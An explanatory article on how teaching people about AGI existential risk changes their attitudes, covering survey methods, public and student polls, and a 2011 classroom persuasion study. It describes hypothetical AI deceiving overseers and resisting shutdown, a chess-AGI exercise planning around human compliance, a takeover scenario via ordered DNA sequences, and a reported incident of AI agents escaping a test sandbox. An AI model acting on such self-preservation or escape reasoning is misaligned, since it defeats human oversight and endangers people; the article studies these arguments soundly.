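# Educating People About AGI Risk and What It Does to Their Attitudes

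## What perceived stakes are and how a change in them is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Existential risk from AI is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Since the early 2010s, teachers, researchers and campaigners have explained this risk to people who do not work on it through lectures, essays, news items, videos and survey experiments. Some have checked whether their audience's views changed. Their findings depend a good deal on which view they asked about and whom they compared the audience with.

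AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses a stricter definition of AGI than most. In its 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

The argument for the risk is roughly that companies are building systems that act with less and less supervision, and nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system pursues the goals its makers intend. In the journal version of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who summarizes the problem as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A capable system with slightly wrong goals could have reason to deceive its overseers and resist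 shutdown, since either would help it reach those goals. If AI also starts to improve AI faster than people can follow, they may get no chance to correct the mistake. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also describes fears that people could use AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure.

When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Such an estimate is nicknamed P(doom). The researchers' median was 5% in 2023. In the next round, from December 2024, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Because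 there is no known correct answer, a study of lessons on AI risk can measure how far people's estimates moved, but not whether they became more accurate.

### Six answers that can move separately

Perceived stakes, strictly, are how large and how bad a person expects AGI's effect on the world to be. Studies often run this together with other things. Take an invented student who answers six questions before and after a lesson on AI risk:

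| What the question measures | Example of a question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Have you heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction? | Yes | Yes |
| Estimated probability | How likely is that, from 0% to 100%? | 10% | 20% |
| Expected severity | If advanced AI went badly wrong, how bad could it get? | Extinction | Extinction |
| Worry | How often does the thought trouble you? | Rarely | Rarely |
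| Priority | Which global problem should come first? | Climate change, then AI | Climate change, then AI |
| Support for policy | Should governments restrict the most powerful systems? | Unsure | Unsure |

She has doubled her P(doom) and changed nothing else. This could be reasonable, because she may think severe climate damage is almost certain, or that nobody knows what to do about AI. But a researcher would report a large effect if they asked her only for a probability, and no effect if they asked only for a ranking.

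Concern ratings in real surveys can also reflect both how likely a harm seems and how severe it would be. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, for instance through deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserves substantial or extreme concern. For AI that lets dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses, the figure was 73%. It seems unlikely that the respondents expected deepfakes to do more damage than a man-made pandemic, so presumably they thought deepfakes more likely. But Grace and colleagues concede that their question cannot separate likelihood from severity.

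One way round this is to fix the severity and ask only for the probability, as in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts in 37 countries. According to Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?*, catastrophic harm in the study meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, and the highest estimate for any of the 24 risks up to 2030 was 21.5%, for AI systems that acquire dangerous capabilities. That figure is not directly comparable with a P(doom) of 10%, because a million deaths is thousands of times fewer than extinction would involve.

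People can also consider a risk severe without giving it priority. Of the researchers who read Russell's argument in the 2023 survey, 54% called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) grants that advanced AI could pose extreme risks but puts more urgent harms first. The best-known public text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023), is only about priority. Its signatories want the world to make reducing this risk "a global priority", as it should with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, so people with a P(doom) of 1% or 50% could both sign it.

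A small probability of extinction can become a high priority when multiplied by the number of lives at stake. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, notes that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Yet until recently he worried more about climate change, though he knew he had thought much less about AI.

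Support for policy is an even less direct measure of perceived stakes. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or a similar outcome, and 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it gets. But they were split on how fast AI should progress over the next five years. Slower progress would make 35% most optimistic for humanity's future, while 39% said the same of faster progress.

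### How to tell whether the lesson did it

The simplest study has a pre-post design. The researcher asks the same people the same questions before and after the information intervention (the lesson, essay, video or talk) and compares the answers. Other events between the two surveys can also change the answers. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, Axios reported. A teacher who surveyed a class in August and again in late September would have measured the combined effect of the course and Coxon's post.

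Researchers use a control group to separate the effect of the material from the effect of the news. Its members answer the same questions at the same times but get no material on AGI risk, and the news presumably affects them as much as it affects the others. Researchers often give them a placebo, an unrelated text of similar length, so that both groups spend the same time reading and are equally bored by the second questionnaire.

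Here is an invented example. Two groups rate their concern about AI from 0 to 10. One group reads an essay on AI risk, and its average rises from 5.0 to 5.8. The other reads an essay on the history of lighthouses, and its average rises from 5.0 to 5.3. Nobody learned about AI from the lighthouses, so the 0.3 points must have another source: the news, perhaps, or the first questionnaire, which set people thinking. Subtract them:

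(5.8 − 5.0) − (5.3 − 5.0) = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5

The risk essay accounts for 0.5 points, not 0.8, so without the lighthouse group the researcher would have overstated the effect by 60%. The 0.5 estimate also needs a margin of error, because a difference of that size could easily be luck with thirty readers in each group, though almost certainly not with three thousand.

The choice of placebo affects what the 0.5-point difference measures. When the control group reads about lighthouses, the difference includes any effect of thinking about AI at all. A placebo text about AI in hospitals would come closer to isolating the effect of the argument about danger.

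This subtraction assumes that the groups were alike to begin with. Random assignment, where chance decides who reads what, makes them alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, but self-selection, where people decide for themselves, does not. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This result could mean that learning about the subject raises concern, or that people who are already worried are more likely to read about it. Some people also avoid the subject on purpose. Gowers put off reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues AI is dangerous, because he feared it might give him moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. Someone like that does not attend a talk on AI risk, so data collected there leaves them out.

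People who attend an event about AI risk can be very unusual. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study at Harvard University, the audience's mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5% before the event, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The question and answer format differed slightly, and the surveys were separated by more than two years of AI progress, so self-selection probably explains only part of the gap. Still, how views change among people who start at 50% is poor evidence of how they would change among people who start at 5%. Randomly assigning audience members to two groups can make the groups comparable, but the result will still apply only to the sort of person who attends.

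Answers can also change because people guess what the researcher or speaker wants to hear, which is called the demand effect. Someone who has just read four pages on how AI might kill everyone can work out the expected answer to "How concerned are you about AI?", while the lighthouse reader has much less to go on. The placebo therefore does not remove the demand effect, and some of the 0.5 points may come from politeness. To reduce the effect, researchers can hide the AI questions among questions on other subjects, or ask again some weeks later, when the wish to please has had time to fade. The problem is probably worst in a classroom where the teacher also grades the students.

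### Probabilities for something that has never happened

A concern score of 5.8 can be interpreted only within its questionnaire. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that a probability, too, is less firm than it looks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that they republished in 2026, they go through the ways a forecaster could justify such a number. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from the past crashes of similar drivers. AI extinction has no such record, and the usual stand-ins, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, don't show whether people will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Physics helps forecasters estimate the chance of an asteroid impact when past cases are lacking, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves judgement, and Lohn (2026), in *Beyond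 P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that experts often fall back on their best guesses because they lack evidence.

This is a serious objection for a government that wants to know the size of the risk. It matters less to someone who wants to know what a lesson did to people, since a guess is still evidence of what the guesser thinks. But guesses change with how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, and asked others for its probability by given years. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 with the second. When they asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. Grace and colleagues also note that college graduates gave a P(doom) nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the question included example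 odds of rare events. A before-and-after study therefore has to use exactly the same wording both times, and effects from studies with different wordings are hard to rank by size.

People also use P(doom) for several different events. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts it at over 10% within the next decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. The researcher survey is carefully worded, but Katja Grace, who leads it, admits in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody can tell how much of the stated probability is for literal extinction and how much is for severe disempowerment. She is less worried that people write 5% when they mean "practically never", arguing that someone whose real guess is one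 in a million would round to 0% or 1%.

The same risk estimate can mean different things to a speaker and a listener. Axios observes that inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while hardly anyone outside would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. A student whose estimate rises from 1% to 10% after a talk may have become more afraid, or may have picked up the speaker's way of talking.

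The choice between mean and median also matters. The researchers' mean in 2023 was more than three times their median because a minority gave very high answers. If everyone in an audience of a hundred starts at 5% and a talk moves ten of them to 95%, the mean rises by nine points and the median stays the same.

### Whether the question plants the idea

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Some questions also told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will one day exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thinks almost any answer to those questions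 could be used to support an alarming conclusion. He would rather see a careful analysis of each risk. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complains that the survey invites speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism.

Grace replied to the magazine that it is important to know whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. Her later defence in the AI Impacts FAQ addresses some of the same points without mentioning Dietterich. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few can have quit in protest. The median answer was 5% both for researchers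 who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines and for everyone else. The three questions directly about extinction do not contain the assumption that Dietterich dislikes, and their medians were 5% or 10%.

This is good evidence against the suspicion that worried researchers were overrepresented in the survey. It is weaker evidence against Dietterich's complaint, which is about the question rather than who answered it. The question might plant the idea of extinction especially in people who have hardly thought about it, so that group's 5% fits his view as well as Grace's.

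In a study of teaching, the first questionnaire already teaches people that they can put a number on the chance of extinction by AI. If that alone raises concern, a control group that fills in the same questionnaire will show the rise, and subtracting the control group's change will remove it along with the rest of the 0.3 points. Dietterich's objection therefore weakens claims about how high people's P(doom) is more than claims about how much a lesson changed it. A researcher who still worries that the questionnaire primes people for the lesson can drop it, assign people at random and compare the groups' answers only after the lesson. This usually requires a larger sample, because the researcher doesn't know where each person started.

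## What the public and students think without any instruction

Polls give a rough picture of what people think about AGI risk before anyone teaches them about it. They are worse at showing how views change. According to Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics, most surveys of opinion about AI capture a single moment, and comparable data is rare. But pollsters have kept a few questions the same for long enough to track opinion over time.

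### How concern has moved since 2016

In 2016 the polling company YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and only 5% chose robots or AI. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) describes a sudden rise of ten points after six years of tracking. ChatGPT had recently become popular, and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction was in the headlines.

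Americans grew uneasy about AI at about the same time. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share who said they were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It has hardly changed since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

Concern about extinction followed a different course, falling through the end of 2024 and rising again in 2025. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% answered "very" or "somewhat". The share was 43% when YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November, and 36% at the end of 2024, as the trade site MarketingProfs reported. YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June.

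While Pew's figure moved by two points, YouGov's fell by ten and then regained seven. Anyone who used general unease about AI as a measure of fear of extinction would have missed both changes. The fall is fairly certain because the first poll was very large, but the recovery is less certain. The June 2025 poll had a margin of error of about four points. If the March poll had the same, the margin for the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, which a rise of six points barely exceeds.

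It isn't obvious why concern fell. The April 2023 poll came soon after technology leaders had called for a pause on AI research in an open letter, so concern may have been unusually high at the time.

Views on other harms have also moved in different directions. In August 2024, 48% of American workers told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry. By June 2025, that had fallen to 31%, even though the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively had risen from 34% to 47% over the previous six months. A single score for "concern about AI" would hide these differences.

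People who say they know the most about AI are also the most worried about it. In the late 2024 poll, 49% of those who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. Self-selection could explain this, and people rated their own knowledge. Age, sex and politics are weak predictors of who worries. Clearer Thinking, a group that builds tools for better reasoning, tried to predict people's overall concern about AI from such traits, and its model explained only 8% of the variation.

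### The polls of September 2026

Pew's latest survey ended on June 28, 2026. In July, AI agents made by OpenAI escaped their closed system during a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jacob Coxon published his resignation post in early September, and several pollsters began surveys within days.

The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults for Politico between September 13 and 15. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The subtitle of The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes about two-thirds of respondents as warning of "moderate risk", which understates the result, since more people chose one of the two stronger answers than chose "moderate".

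Public First put the same questions to more than two thousand people in each of five other countries: Britain, Germany, Spain, France and Canada. According to Irtafax's Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 55% and 65% of people in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk, and between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none. On average, 12% thought destruction almost certain, so Americans were more pessimistic than most.

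Taken literally, the American figure of 17% would mean that about one adult in six is far more pessimistic than the typical AI researcher, whose median estimate was 10% in the latest survey. Some of these adults surely do believe it, but others probably picked the most negative-sounding answer to show that they dislike where AI is going.

Two other American polls from that month had similar results. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, most people worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people will use AI to harm others. Many wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely.

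The gap between YouGov's 43% in June 2025 and Quinnipiac's 73% is not evidence of a thirty-point rise, because the polls asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked about a threat to survival, which people agree to more readily than the end of the human race, the subject of YouGov's question. In Britain, where YouGov asked whether AI could "eventually pose a threat to humanity", 75% were concerned. The closest like-for-like comparison, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, suggests that fear of extinction has grown, but not among everyone. Concern among American liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives stayed at around 45%.

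People may have learned something, but a poll can't separate the effect of learning from the effect of news, and there was a lot of news in September. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly backed Coxon, saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", Axios reported. Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence. Millions of people were also using AI at work and forming their own opinion of it. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reports a poll taken after a week of warnings.

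The same problem applies to the earlier figures. It is hard to credit education with the recovery in 2025, because people were presumably also giving talks and writing essays about the risk in 2024, when the figures fell.

National polls are also far too coarse to detect most teaching. Suppose campaigners gave a thousand lectures in a year, each to a hundred Americans, and every listener became newly concerned. They would have changed 100,000 minds among roughly 260 million adults, or about 0.04%. A poll with a three-point margin of error would need to be about eighty times more precise to detect that change. A flat trend is therefore no evidence against the lectures, and movements of several points almost certainly come from things that reach tens of millions of people, such as ChatGPT or a month of front-page coverage.

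### Why so few people put AI first

Many people who tell pollsters that AI could end humanity don't rank it among their top issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presents a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters listed AI among their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, left AI out of their top two.

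If 27% expect extinction and 25% expect it without giving AI priority, only about 2% both expect extinction and put AI in their top two. The rest of the 6% who put AI in their top two, about 4% of respondents, don't think extinction is likely, so they must care about AI for some other reason, perhaps jobs.

The gap is not new. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 US adults, partly to check YouGov's results with different questions. Together, the two sets of answers from that spring show how far the apparent level of alarm depends on the wording:

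| Question to US adults, April 2023 | Pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Are you concerned about the possibility that AI will end the human race? | YouGov | 46% |
| Is AI likely to cause human extinction, at any time? | YouGov | 44% |
| Do you worry at least a fair amount about AI's negative effects in daily life? | Rethink Priorities | 28% |
| Is extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years? | Rethink Priorities | 22% |
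| Is extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years? | Rethink Priorities | 9% |
| Is AI the most likely cause of human extinction? | Rethink Priorities | 4% |

These findings are mostly consistent with each other. As Rethink Priorities points out, people can be "concerned" about extinction without thinking it likely. Nearly everyone would find extinction awful, so even a small chance of it can be enough for them to say they are concerned. People can also believe that AI will eventually cause human extinction and still see no reason to think about it this year. The share who call extinction likely drops sharply when the question includes a deadline.

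People who rate dangers one at a time can be concerned about all of them, but people asked for the likeliest cause of extinction have to choose. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans to choose in 2023, 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. AI was on the list they were given, and the 4% might well have been lower if people had needed to think of it themselves. Even in YouGov's survey, where people could express as much concern as they liked about each danger, at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did.

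It is even harder for AI to rank among voters' top issues, because people then weigh it against everyday concerns such as rent. When Britain's statistics office asked about important issues facing the country in June 2026, the most common answers were the cost of living (88%), the health service (78%) and the economy (70%) (ONS, 2026). When it asked how AI could affect people badly, they most often chose trouble telling whether news is fake (81%) and the use of their data without consent (77%). Fears for jobs are strong in Britain too. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people worry about AI's economic effects, and one in five think it will create civil unrest. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* adds that only 24% in the King's survey thought AI was positive for humanity.

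Such harms probably trouble people more because they are easier to picture. Rethink Priorities found that people's daily worry correlated more strongly with expecting AI to be harmful overall than with expecting extinction. The pollsters suggest that people can more easily imagine losing a job than everyone dying, and feel they can do something about job loss. In a spring 2026 YouGov poll about technology in general, 84% of Americans were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 41% about a technology ending the human race.

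Part of the gap, though, comes from people who hardly have an opinion until a pollster asks for one. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 67% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. In an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo, 61% thought it likely that "AI will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence" (reported by Android Central, 2025). The questions differ and were asked two years apart, but it's hard to believe that so many people became more doubtful about AI surpassing humans during two years of rapid progress. More likely, many people would call either statement plausible if asked about it.

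Rethink Priorities itself worried about such "pseudo-opinions". It also checked whether people hid or exaggerated their views to make a good impression. It asked them to guess what percentage of other Americans think extinction within ten years is at least moderately likely, because someone who is embarrassed by a belief may still report honestly that others hold it. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, while 9% said they held the belief themselves. If anything, this suggests that people were slightly reluctant to admit the belief, though they may simply have guessed wrong about other Americans.

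Jain's title says that these voters don't care, which seems too harsh because a question that lets voters name only two issues can't distinguish someone who ranks AI third from someone who never thinks about it. The gap also affects how much a lesson can change. If half the class is already concerned about extinction, a lesson can at most double that share, whereas a 5% share who put AI first could grow twentyfold, though that growth would be much harder to achieve.

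### Students

Many of the experiments on teaching AI risk use students, so this section covers them separately. Concern about AI is still rising in their age group, along with worry about jobs, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The King's survey, described in Desmarais's *Mass unemployment, civil unrest* (2026), covered over 4,500 people, including university students, but it was mainly about work.

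Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, surveyed 139 students between November 2024 and February 2025, mostly graduate students of computer science and data science at one private US university. The students rated their concern about twelve named risks, such as privacy and job displacement, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then rated how risky they found ten uses of AI, such as a smart-home assistant that learns its owner's habits. The questionnaire did not name the risks of these uses.

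The named risks averaged 3.70 and the scenarios 2.98. (The paper gives the scenario average as 3.10 in one place, but the ten individual scores average 2.98.) Privacy scored 3.98 as a named risk but only 3.14 in the smart home scenario. Yu and colleagues conclude that students know the names of the risks but don't recognize them in practice.

That may be so, but the students could also have been sensible. "Privacy" on a list of risks brings to mind the worst that could happen to one's data. A smart-home assistant is a particular gadget with obvious uses, and it might not endanger privacy very much, so a student could worry about privacy in general and still be willing to use one.

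The survey did not ask about extinction. The closest item, "general AI risks", scored lowest of the twelve, at 2.99, while misuse scored highest, at 4.01. Students were worried about almost every specific harm but only moderately concerned about "general AI risks". A researcher who asks a class how concerned it is about "AI risk" may therefore underestimate the students' concern.

An instructor in global politics at a public university in an American city, writing as dvd (2026), gives a much fuller picture. His students had already read about AI risk and heard him lecture on it, and most had nearly finished a project with an AI coding tool, so their views are not a clean baseline. He also summarizes discussions rather than counting answers, and students may speak differently in front of a teacher whose opinions they know. The account is still useful because it includes the students' reasons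 for their views, which polls rarely record.

The students mostly thought that AI could not go rogue, because it doesn't want anything. They reasoned that it does nothing until somebody types a prompt, and then does what the prompt says. They discussed the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips takes the iron from people's blood, and replied that a machine clever enough to do this would also understand that nobody had asked for it. Many suspected that companies talk about extinction to distract from job losses and their own legal responsibility. They also saw little sign of rapid progress. Chatbots had been good enough for their homework for three years, so to them AI was a mature product with a new version every year, like the iPhone.

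None of the students in his summer course had heard of the attack on Hugging Face. When he described it, they were unimpressed: "OpenAI told a model to do some hacking and then it did some hacking." Students may never hear about an event that seems momentous to people who follow AI, or they may interpret it differently.

Yet the same students expected AI to ruin their lives. At least a plurality agreed that it would have taken the jobs they hoped for by the time they graduated, and many raised their hands for "I believe I will personally starve to death" because of AI's effects on the economy. They thought the stakes were very high, but their P(doom), at least from rogue AI, was close to zero, so their answers to a questionnaire only about extinction would have made them look unconcerned.

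Results may differ in other classrooms. An instructor who replied to dvd had also taught undergraduates at a state school, with more emphasis on existential risk. That instructor found that the arguments convinced some students, but many stayed sceptical in various ways.

Dvd's students also liked the idea of an AI pause. They wanted companies to stop deploying AI for a while so that people could adjust their careers, but they were fine with companies training better models in the meantime, because they thought a better model would be less likely to cause a meltdown at a power plant. Campaigners against extinction risk usually want to halt training instead. In the Politico poll, 48% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development, but they may have had different reasons, with some thinking about superintelligence and others about getting their first job.

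## Teaching the argument to undergraduates

Dvd's students doubted that a machine with no wishes of its own could turn against people. Fifteen years earlier, a philosophy teacher, Geoff Anders, had built a lesson that addresses this doubt. In the spring of 2011 he spent three sessions on AGI with each of two undergraduate classes at a Catholic college, and surveyed the students before and after. In *AGI threat persuasion study*, Anders (2011) says openly that he aimed to move the students as far as possible towards believing that an AGI will soon cause human extinction. As far as he knew, this was the first such study.

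After the sessions, the students expected AGI to have a larger and worse impact on the world. The shift was statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be small. It was a shift in how much the students thought was at stake, whereas Anders had aimed at a more specific belief, that extinction is coming soon.

### The three sessions

Anders's courses were mainly about how to build and assess arguments. He taught his students that if an argument has flaws, they can find them. If they take their time and still find none, they should consider that there may be none, in which case the conclusion has to be true, whatever it is. Before the sessions, he had told them nothing about AI except that the arguments about it were "awesome" or "epic".

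Anders used some of the material to make powerful AI feel real. He went through things computers had done that people once said they never could, such as winning at chess. He showed a video of BigDog, a four-legged walking robot, because many people find it "freaky". He didn't comment on this because he didn't want the students to think he was trying to unsettle them. He also played two clips from *Terminator 2*. The first shows a future war between people and robots. In the second, which he chose for its ominous dialogue, the characters discuss how people came to build Skynet, the AI that fights humans in that war.

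In the main exercise, the students had to plan on behalf of an AGI whose goal was to become the best possible chess player. They first proposed studying the rules and calculating moves. Anders objected that a thunderstorm could cut the power and turn the AGI off, and then it would never be the best at anything. He added that people who did nothing but study chess would starve.

The AGI needed a backup generator, but the humans might not want to install one. Anders told the students they had solved the power problem and replaced it with "the human compliance problem". He kept asking, "And how would the AI do that?", and the students had to work out the next step.

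The exercise leads from a harmless goal to a plan for getting around people, without malice at any step. This is a fairly good answer to the objection that AI doesn't want anything, because the chess AGI needs electricity even though it has no wish to live. Dvd's students also objected that a machine this clever would understand that nobody had asked for such behaviour. The exercise doesn't answer that objection, because it assumes that the AGI cares only about chess and so would ignore what people meant even if it understood them perfectly.

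In a thread about the study on the forum LessWrong, *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness*, one reader was very surprised by how little prompting it took before at least a few students imagined AGIs far more creative and powerful than the one in *Terminator 2*. The reader thought this more important than the change in the average. *AGI Ruin*, a later list of reasons to expect disaster, includes a scenario of this more inventive kind, in which an AGI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It then persuades someone who doesn't know an AGI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they assemble into a microscopic factory. A student who comes up with a plan like this has learned something about the argument that a rating of AGI's impact would not measure.

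### From "almost any goals" to catastrophe

Anders's paper sets out the case as a numbered list, which he calls the "AGI Apocalypse Argument". Slightly simplified, it ends like this:

12. For almost any goals an AGI might have, pursuing them with an overwhelmingly large impact on the world would be catastrophic for humans.
13. So if people invent an AGI with almost any goals, there will be a catastrophe.
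14. If people invent an AGI soon, and step 13 is right, there will be a catastrophe soon.
15. So there will be a catastrophe soon.

Step 13 follows from step 12 only if an AGI would pursue its goals on such a scale, and the chess exercise makes this easier to believe. Step 15 requires AGI to arrive soon, as one reader pointed out, and reasoning about goals cannot establish that.

The usual support for step 12 is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* quotes. Bostrom argues that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. Electricity, for example, is useful for chess and for nearly everything else. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* illustrates the resulting conflict with one person who wants everything to be red and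 another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two are still rivals if each project could fail for lack of energy. The argument works for an agent that wants as much as possible of something, but it is much less clear whether it works for a system with a milder preference for some outcome. Step 12 is weaker if AGI turns out to be the second kind of system.

Critics had questioned the step from "almost any goals" to an actual catastrophe before Anders taught it. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) described a similar argument, in which people build an AGI whose design comes from "the vast majority of mind-architectures" that would not keep humans around. Goertzel, who was trying to build an AGI himself, thought the reasoning made sense given its premises, but he didn't accept them.

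Readers of Anders's paper were blunter. One wrote that almost all possible computer programs crash, so the same reasoning would prove that the programs people use will crash. Another added that almost all strings of characters are gibberish, yet most books are readable. Programmers and authors don't choose their code or words at random, and the designers of an AGI wouldn't choose its design at random either.

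The share of possible goals that are deadly doesn't by itself determine how likely an AGI is to be safe. Suppose that only a hundred of a million possible goals are safe. An AGI with a randomly chosen goal then has a 0.01% chance of being safe. If its designers aim for a safe goal and succeed nine times out of ten, the chance is 90%, even though the share of deadly goals is the same. The claim that "almost any" AGI would be deadly also has no definite meaning until someone decides how to count possible AGIs, because there are infinitely many of them.

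The argument therefore also needs a premise about how hard it is to build an AI with the right goals. Later versions often include the premise that this is much harder than building an AI that merely looks good enough to sell.

Defenders of Anders's version instead replied that most programs do crash at first, but programmers test and repair them before anyone outside the office sees it. If an AGI tries to take over the world the first time somebody runs it, nobody will be able to repair it. A one-in-ten failure rate, which a software company could tolerate, would then mean a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

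The critics did not accept that the first failure would be so grave. They expected the first machine intelligences to be stupid, the testing tools to improve, and trustworthy machines to help keep later ones in check. A defender answered that if the early code is that full of bugs, the first version to work really well is unlikely to also have the right goals. The two sides disagree about whether there will be a period when AGIs are capable enough to reveal their faults but too weak to do permanent damage. A long period like this would let designers learn from mistakes as other engineers do, but neither side had much evidence about it in 2011.

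### What the surveys can show

Both of Anders's classes had the same lessons, so there was no control group. One reader in the LessWrong thread found the result unsurprising, because they thought a competent professor who believes in a threat and requires attendance could make undergraduates more afraid of almost anything.

Anders replied that he wasn't sure he needed a group without lessons on AGI, because the first survey already showed what students thought without them. He has a point about the news, since outside events had little time to change many minds over three sessions. But the first survey can't measure the demand effect, in which students give the answers they think their teacher wants, because it arises only with the lessons. Anders tried to limit this effect by appearing neutral and hiding his own views, but students may still have guessed them, since he finds the subject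 "epic" and asked them to watch killer robots.

He had two classes, so he could have used a better design by teaching one about AGI and the other about something else, then surveying both. This would have been less reliable than random assignment, because one class met at 8:30 in the morning and students who choose that time may differ from those who don't. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes a later study that came closer to random assignment by assigning essays according to people's birth dates.

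Anders was more interested in another proposal, to teach a different threat. Readers suggested an alien invasion or the biblical end times. Suppose students taught about AGI raised their rating of its danger by 2 points out of 10, and students taught about aliens raised their rating of the danger from aliens by 1.5. Then three-quarters of the effect might come from hearing a teacher argue well for something frightening, and the remaining half point from whatever is special about AGI.

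These invented numbers would still have to be interpreted carefully. Anders believed in the threat from AGI but presumably not in an alien invasion, which could make him worse at teaching the invasion class. But hardly anyone expects an alien invasion, so those ratings would have more room to rise. A class that teaches the opposite view of AGI seems like a fairer comparison, but the reader who had asked for control groups could not see how to teach it neutrally. Most arguments that AGI won't destroy the world are replies to arguments that it will, and students would have to hear those first.

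Having to argue the AGI's side may also have persuaded the students, apart from anything the exercise taught them. Another reader expected people who have to argue for a position to move towards it, as long as it doesn't offend their deeper beliefs, but knew of no studies to support this. If the reader is right, students who had to plan for the engineers might have moved the other way.

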